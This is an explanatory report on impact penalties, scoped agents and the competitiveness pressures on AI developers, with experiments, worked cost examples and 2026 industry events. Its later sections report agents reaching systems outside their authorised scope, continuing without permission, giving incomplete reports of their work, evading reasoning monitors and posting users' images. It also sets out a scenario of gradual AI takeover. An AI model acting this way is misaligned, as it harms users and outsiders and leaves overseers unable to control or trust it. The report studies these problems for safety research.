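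The agents in the last two rows lost little or no task reward because Krakovna and colleagues chose β to ensure this. For each agent, they tried values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest that still let it earn its full task reward, or at least 90 per cent of it when a neural network made the estimates. A higher β makes the agent give more weight to later tasks and less to the present one. The experiment therefore measures how much damage an agent can avoid while still doing nearly all of its task, not how much reward it would lose by avoiding the rest. Computing the future tasks exactly already took too much memory with three coins, and agents using the estimates still caused about one side effect per run.

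This method also differs from AUP because it ignores gains in ability. An agent that covered the Moon with factories would keep all of its extra reward, as long as it could still do everything an idle agent could.

### Language models since 2025

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests an AUP-style penalty on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model from Anthropic, in text adventure games. At each step the model chooses from about five actions and scores each one for its value in the game. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, act as overseers and score the same actions for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a baseline action. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline is the action with the fewest ethical violations.

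The designers set a target α for the rate of avoidable violations, and λ adjusts during play:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + 0.1(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓ is the number of avoidable violations at that step. If α is 0.10, a step with one violation raises λ by 0.09 and a step with none lowers it by 0.01, so nine steps without violations offset the increase from one violation. The results for two games, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, show the trade-off between violations and reward.

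| Agent | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In the first game, the agent with α at 0.15 committed about 40 per cent fewer violations than the unpenalized agent and earned about the same reward. In the second, the agent with the same target earned about a fifth less reward. How much reward a cautious agent gives up therefore depends heavily on whether the rewarding actions are also the harmful ones. Rewards varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. Sonnet 4.5 played the games and, in separate calls, decided what counted as a violation, so it may miss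 the same violations in both roles.

The paper also proves that a large enough λ makes the agent always choose the baseline action, provided there are finitely many situations and actions and every other action has some penalty. If an action is worth 6 points more than the baseline and has a penalty of 10, the agent stops choosing it once λ reaches 0.6. Above the highest such threshold, the agent always chooses the baseline action. The guarantee on the rate of violations depends on the agent doing this and on the assumption that the baseline is harmless.

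A further test shows why a fixed λ can be a poor choice. An agent crossed a grid while trying not to harm the eight species living there, which were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent once waited for 33 consecutive steps in winter, when moving was fairly safe. An agent with an adjustable λ earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed-λ agent, and harmed animals about as often overall (on 22.9 per cent of steps, compared with 22.5).

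An adjustable λ would help less with the projects in this report. It adjusts in response to violations that have already happened and keeps their average rate low. An agent that caused one global catastrophe in a thousand steps would easily meet a 5 per cent target. According to the paper, the method is less well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Low impact as one rule among five

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds AUP into a larger design for an agent that people can correct or switch off. The agent has five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The gaps between the scores' weights keep the task from overriding the other four.

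For example, if task scores lie between −B and B, no choice of action can improve the task score by more than 2B. Nayebi sets the weight on low impact, α₄, and the weight on the task, α₅, so that

α₄|c| > 2Bα₅

An impact of size |c| then lowers the total score by more than any gain on the task could raise it. If B is 1 and |c| is 0.1, low impact must be weighted more than 20 times as heavily as the task. The limit on the task score serves the same purpose as Armstrong and Levinstein's ceiling on u.

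This ordering would make the agent unsuitable for most ambitious projects. Human approval wouldn't remove the penalty for impact. Nayebi's theorem counts any step with such a penalty as a failure, along with lying and acting without approval. The agent would therefore propose a useless plan with no impact rather than an effective cure with a large one.

Nayebi proves that the chance of failure stays bounded if the agent learns the five scores accurately enough and plans well enough. The paper's main text contains no experiment. Nayebi suggests measuring impact in a language model by comparing the model's internal states, and says that using such measures for agents that work for hours would require richer data.

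### Measuring respect for boundaries

None of these experiments computes Critch's infiltration or exfiltration, so they don't test a boundary-respecting agent directly. The text games are closer to constrained reinforcement learning, in which designers cap some measurable harm and the agent earns as much reward as it can within the cap. In the games, α limits the rate of violations, which include trespassing, spying, stealing and physical harm. But a target of 5 per cent allows the agent to break into a house occasionally, whereas a boundary-respecting agent would need the owner's consent every time. The agent that always took the baseline action committed no avoidable violations and earned 65 per cent of the unpenalized agent's reward in one game and 57 per cent in the other. These figures probably exaggerate how much reward a strict rule sacrifices, since that agent chose at random among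 the least harmful actions, regardless of their reward.

### People as obstacles

In the gridworlds and SafeLife, the effects the designers want are easy to separate from the ones they don't. In a gridworld, the agent's goal is one square and the crate is on another. In SafeLife, the cells it should change are red and the ones it should leave alone are green. Wanted and unwanted effects are much harder to separate in a cancer cure. The simulated tasks are also small enough for the agent to finish without gaining much power.

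The people in these worlds have no interests of their own. When the agent bumps into the pacing person, the person disappears from the board, which changes how well the agent can achieve its random goals. AUP protects the person for the same reason it protects the crate. Turner and colleagues neither assume nor model another agent in SafeLife, although Wainwright and Eckersley had hoped researchers would use its worlds for multiplayer games.

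Even choosing a baseline may require the distinction between people and objects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a door on its way to a shop and lets in a wind that will break a vase. Once the door is open, AUP's step-by-step baseline includes the broken vase, because the vase will break if the agent does nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to close the door. A baseline in which the agent never acted would give it a reason, but would also encourage offsetting, as in the cancer case. In a 2021 interview with Turner on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan suggested that the agent might distinguish the actions of people, which it should respect, from the effects of the wind. Turner said he did not yet know of a clean way to get the benefits of his baseline without the door problem.

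He had chosen that baseline partly so that the penalty would include people's reactions to what the agent does, and his reply to Shah also relied on such reactions. The gridworlds don't test this, because their off-switch works on a timer and no one in them objects to the agent's actions.

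## Commercial agents under competition

The agents in the simulated worlds had no competitors, so an agent that took two extra moves to spare a crate lost only those moves. A company that sells constrained agents could lose its customers to competitors. According to the competitiveness objection, a constrained agent does less or costs more than an unconstrained one, so buyers will prefer unconstrained agents and developers will supply them. A developer that kept the constraint would earn less and have less money to train its next model. Eventually the most capable agents in use would be unconstrained, and the careful developer would have given up its business without making anyone safer.

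The argument fails if the constraint costs very little, if buyers want it enough to pay for it, or if the law requires every developer to keep it. How realistic these conditions are depends on the design and on who suffers when an agent does damage.

### Turner's list of reasons for pessimism

Turner has stated the objection himself, although it counts against AUP. Oliver Habryka, who had recommended a grant for Turner's work, wrote that he thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the central problems of AI alignment. Turner asked other researchers why they might agree with Habryka, and spent five minutes listing the reasons he could think of. He agreed with some of them and thought a sensible critic could raise the others.

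Several of Turner's reasons concern resources. Measuring impact takes computing power, adding the measure to a product takes time, and training takes longer if designers start with a heavy penalty and lower it slowly, as in the procedure for choosing μ. Commercial and social pressure gives developers reasons to cut all of this. Turner also thought it might be much harder to get useful work from low-impact agents.

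His most serious reason applies to a world where people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. Impact measures would probably matter most in that world, and everyone's safety would depend on every developer keeping the penalty strong enough. The first developer to set it too low or drop it "ends the game". If ten developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance per year of doing this, the chance that at least one did would be about 40 per cent in the first year and 92 per cent within five years.

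This arithmetic is frightening only if a single unconstrained agent can do irreparable harm. If it can't, a reckless developer harms some people, and the rest can sue the company or change the law before the next agent is released. Most commercial agents so far have been unable to do irreparable harm. But responding afterward wouldn't work for an AI that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to sue or change the law.

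Turner also quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who doubts that low impact addresses the most likely kind of failure. Christiano wants AI to help people out of a difficult situation, for example by negotiating agreements, improving institutions and building better-aligned AI. He fears that AI will make the world change faster and faster until people no longer understand what is happening or how to steer it. They would carry on because they wouldn't trust their competitors to give them time to stop. Over months or years, the world would "drift off the rails". He asks in what sense this outcome has a larger objective impact than the help people wanted.

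A penalty based on a long list of facts can't distinguish successful institutions from runaway change, because both would alter most of the list. AUP does slightly better because it penalizes gains in power, and an AI that gradually takes over decisions gains power. But its one-step comparison could miss a slow drift, as it could miss a lunar industry built month by month. Boundaries don't help much either, because no agent crosses one without consent if every manager willingly hands one more decision to an AI because other companies have done so.

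Christiano does describe one situation in which people would need low-impact AI. They would have the technology to transform the world quickly but would all have decided not to, so their main worry would be doing it by accident. He thinks this situation is unlikely but worth planning for. The competitiveness objection would be much weaker in it, because rivals would also have agreed to hold back.

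### An electrician's goal and scope

Customers already pay for constraints in other trades. Someone who hires an electrician wants the lights to work, but also wants him to stay out of the bedroom drawers. Critch bases a theory of AI agents, scoped consequentialism, on this arrangement. Ordinary consequentialism means choosing actions by their results alone. A scoped consequentialist agent reasons within a scope and chooses actions within that scope that are effective for reaching its goal.

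In Critch's example, two boundaries limit the electrician. He may enter the householder's home only with her permission, so he may not sneak in to unplug a heater, even if this would prevent an electrical fault. Once she has let him in, he may affect the rest of her life only through the repair. For example, he may change her evening by getting the oven to work, but not by reading her letters.

The difference from plain consequentialism is clearest when overstepping would help. Suppose the e-mail sent through the hacked thermostat asked the householder's mother to bring new wire cutters. An agent that cared only about finishing the repair would send it, but Critch still counts it as a violation. He does allow for small lapses. If the electrician overhears a phone call and jokes about the television series being discussed, nobody needs to complain to his employer.

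The scope also limits what the electrician has to think about. He must consider whether a wire can carry the current, but he doesn't have to predict how working lights will affect the price of candles. A scoped agent could therefore be much cheaper to run than a low-impact one, which has to estimate its effect on everything its designers listed. An agent repairing a company's billing software would need a good model of the software but very little knowledge of unrelated things such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

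Scoped consequentialism therefore partly answers the competitiveness objection. An electrician who wandered through the house might find some faults sooner, but he would lose customers, because the scope protects the people who pay him. It protects the neighbours less, since if he throws old cable over their fence, the householder saves the cost of disposal and may never find out.

### Authorised scope in today's agents

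Commercial agents' authorised scopes resemble an electrician's instructions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI recommends developers using the model, released in November 2026, specify the result they want and the decisions that need the user's input. The suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. It should stop to ask if the task's scope changes greatly, something blocks it, or the user has to make a decision. It should also check before doing anything irreversible or destructive.

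The advice about irreversible actions is more like an impact penalty than a boundary. It works like the alarm in the cancer case, where operators review an agent's largest effects before it acts. OpenAI has also tried to reduce the delay that asking causes, by letting developers give the model a tool for sending the user a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent that needs permission for one step in twenty can then finish most of the other nineteen while it waits.

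An agent's scope differs from a boundary in whose permission counts, because the agent asks its user but the action may affect someone else. A user can let an agent delete the user's own files, but deleting a colleague's files requires the colleague's consent, and a prompt with only the instruction "ask the user first" doesn't distinguish the two cases. A scope can also be much narrower than any boundary, as when an employer forbids an agent to read public web pages even though reading them would harm nobody.

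Scopes also differ in how people enforce them. A written scope works only if the agent understands and follows it. In one evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, told agents to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The institute also gave the agents a live internet connection so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It meant them to attack only the simulated network, but the connection also let them reach systems outside it. OpenAI counts 19 events in its account of the episode, two involving its model GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models.

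Critch advises designers who confine AI systems to define the boundary by the flow of information rather than by what people prefer, because an observer can count the bits that cross it. Unplugging a cable stops that flow, unlike an instruction to leave a system alone, which expresses a preference. OpenAI moved towards controlling the flow when it resumed training its most capable models in the autumn of 2026 with their internet access cut off. A customer's agent can't always be cut off this way. An agent that has to book a flight needs the internet, so its users must rely more on the written scope.

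### Who bears the loss

Suppose a task is worth 100 to the company that buys an agent. A constraint on the agent reduces that value by 10 per cent but eliminates a 2 per cent chance that the agent causes a loss of 1,000.

| | Constrained agent | Unconstrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the task to the buyer | 90 | 100 |
| Expected loss | 0 | 20 |
| Value after the expected loss | 90 | 80 |
| What the buyer sees if outsiders bear the loss | 90 | 100 |

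If the agent can only damage the buyer's own records, the constrained agent is worth 90 to the buyer and the unconstrained one 80, so the buyer keeps the constraint without any law requiring it. If the loss falls on outsiders, the unconstrained agent is worth 100 to the buyer, who then drops the constraint. The buyer gains 10 and the outsiders lose 20 on average, which leaves society 10 worse off. A developer can't fix this by explaining the risk better, because a fully informed buyer would still choose the unconstrained agent.

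Let V be the value of the task, c the share of it that the constraint costs, L the possible loss, d the amount by which the constraint reduces the chance of that loss, and s the share of the loss that the buyer bears. The buyer keeps the constraint if

cV < s · d · L

With the numbers above, this condition is 10 < 20s, so the buyer must bear more than half of the loss. The constraint must also reduce the risk enough. If it only reduced the chance of a loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, a buyer who bore the whole loss would get 80 from either agent and have no reason to prefer the careful one.

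Liability law can raise s by making the buyer, or the developer, pay the people harmed. But the victims have to find out which agent caused the loss and prove it. If they succeed in only 40 per cent of cases, the buyer expects to pay 8 and still drops the constraint. A company also can't lose more in court than it owns, so a small one with only 300 expects to pay at most 6.

Compulsory insurance would address the problem of the small company. An insurer that expected to pay out 20 on an unconstrained agent would have to charge at least 20, and the buyer would see that cost before anything went wrong. But the insurer would need a decent estimate of the risk, and a new model has no accident record. A law could instead require the constraint directly, which avoids estimating the loss in each case. Legislators would then have to define an acceptable scope for agents that do thousands of different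 jobs.

### Why an impact penalty costs more on larger tasks

The example used a fixed cost of 10 per cent. That may be reasonable for an authorised scope, if an agent working for ten departments needs about ten times as many permissions as one working for a single department. A general impact penalty behaves differently because it limits the total change. Suppose that a task's value grows with its impact, and the penalty stops the agent from delivering a value of more than 90 in any one task. Suppose also that the possible loss is always ten times the task's value, with the same 2 per cent chance.

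| Value of the task | Cost of a scope | Cost of an impact penalty | Expected loss with no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 910 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,910 | 2,000 |

On the smallest task, a buyer who bears the whole loss would accept either constraint. On the middle one, the impact penalty costs more than four times as much as the damage it prevents, so the buyer would not keep it even under full liability. The scope still costs only half the expected loss.

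The comparison changes if the possible loss grows much faster than the task, as it may with catastrophic risks. If the largest task had a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000, the expected loss would be 20,000, and giving up 9,910 to avoid it would be worthwhile. But a scope that prevented the same loss while giving up only 1,000 would be better, so the impact penalty is worth using only where people doubt that the scope will hold.

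A company could avoid most of the cost by splitting the largest task into more than a hundred small ones and giving each to a separate low-impact agent, but it would also lose most of the protection, because the small impacts could add up to a large one. The scope's figure of 10 per cent for the cost is plausible for work inside a company's own systems, but a dam that needs the consent of 20,000 households would cost its builder far more.

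### The Astra models

Figures for c in real products are scarce, though its value matters a great deal. If c were a fifth, roughly as in whichever of the two text games had the higher c, the two sides of the inequality would be equal even for a buyer who bears the whole loss.

The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a new test of how models behave on very difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time when run without the finished product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that the new model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks.

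Since GPT-6 Astra is also the more capable model, these results suggest that developers can sometimes improve performance and obedience together. They don't show how much useful work a model leaves undone to stay in scope, because the test counts only how often it oversteps. A model that gave up at the first difficulty would also score 0 per cent. A perfect score on one test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

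OpenAI now monitors all tool-using work by customers' copies of GPT-6 Astra, and it acknowledges that this takes significant computing power. Turner's list included this kind of overhead, and OpenAI, a leading company, accepted it on its main product while competing hard for business customers.

The tension between finishing a task and staying in scope was clearer in the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but cancelled the launch in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at keeping to the limits its users set. It would continue without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done.

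The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. The two changes may well be connected. An agent that lacks a permission it needs can report the problem or look for a way around it. If its training rewards it for getting past obstacles, it may learn to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the right balance is difficult to find and that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

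OpenAI cancelled the launch, although the simplest version of the competitiveness objection predicts that a company will sell the more capable model. The worked example suggests a reason. Much of the damage would have fallen on OpenAI's paying customers, since a customer whose agent oversteps may lose its own data, and one that gets a false report may build on work that nobody did. OpenAI was also under close public scrutiny after earlier incidents. Both factors raise s. OpenAI probably gave up only a modest amount by waiting, because it could continue to sell GPT-6 Astra.

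OpenAI waited about seven weeks before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, including those of agents at work. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work to users. GPT-6.2's reporting was still worse than that of the model already on sale, although it may have been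 better than GPT-6.1's. OpenAI seems to have kept its standard on scope and accepted a smaller decline in reporting.

### Outsiders and unilateral promises

In 2026, AI systems also affected outsiders like those in the worked example. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had gained access to the online systems of other organisations, which had not agreed to take part. In a different kind of failure, OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing websites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The people in such pictures might never learn that an agent had published them, so they would have little chance of getting compensation.

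These incidents had consequences for the laboratories, including pauses in training and public calls from both companies for a slower pace. But many of those consequences came about because the laboratories or the victims made the incidents public. A less prominent developer whose agent did the same thing without publicity might face none.

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 fits the objection much better than OpenAI's cancelled launch does. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this promise. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

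A company with a long lead can pause for two months and still be ahead, whereas one that is level with its rivals may lose its customers. The new policy therefore requires a pause only if the company has a significant lead. But developers are most tempted to skip precautions when the race is close, which is when the policy doesn't require a pause. If every company adopted the policy and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause, even if all of them would have preferred to pause together.

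A court or a legislature could change this, depending on which companies its rule covers. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. If the order applied only to OpenAI, its customers could move to another developer, which might be less careful. A requirement on every company that sells agents in the United States would remove most of this disadvantage at home, but American companies would still have to compete abroad with developers that the requirement didn't cover.
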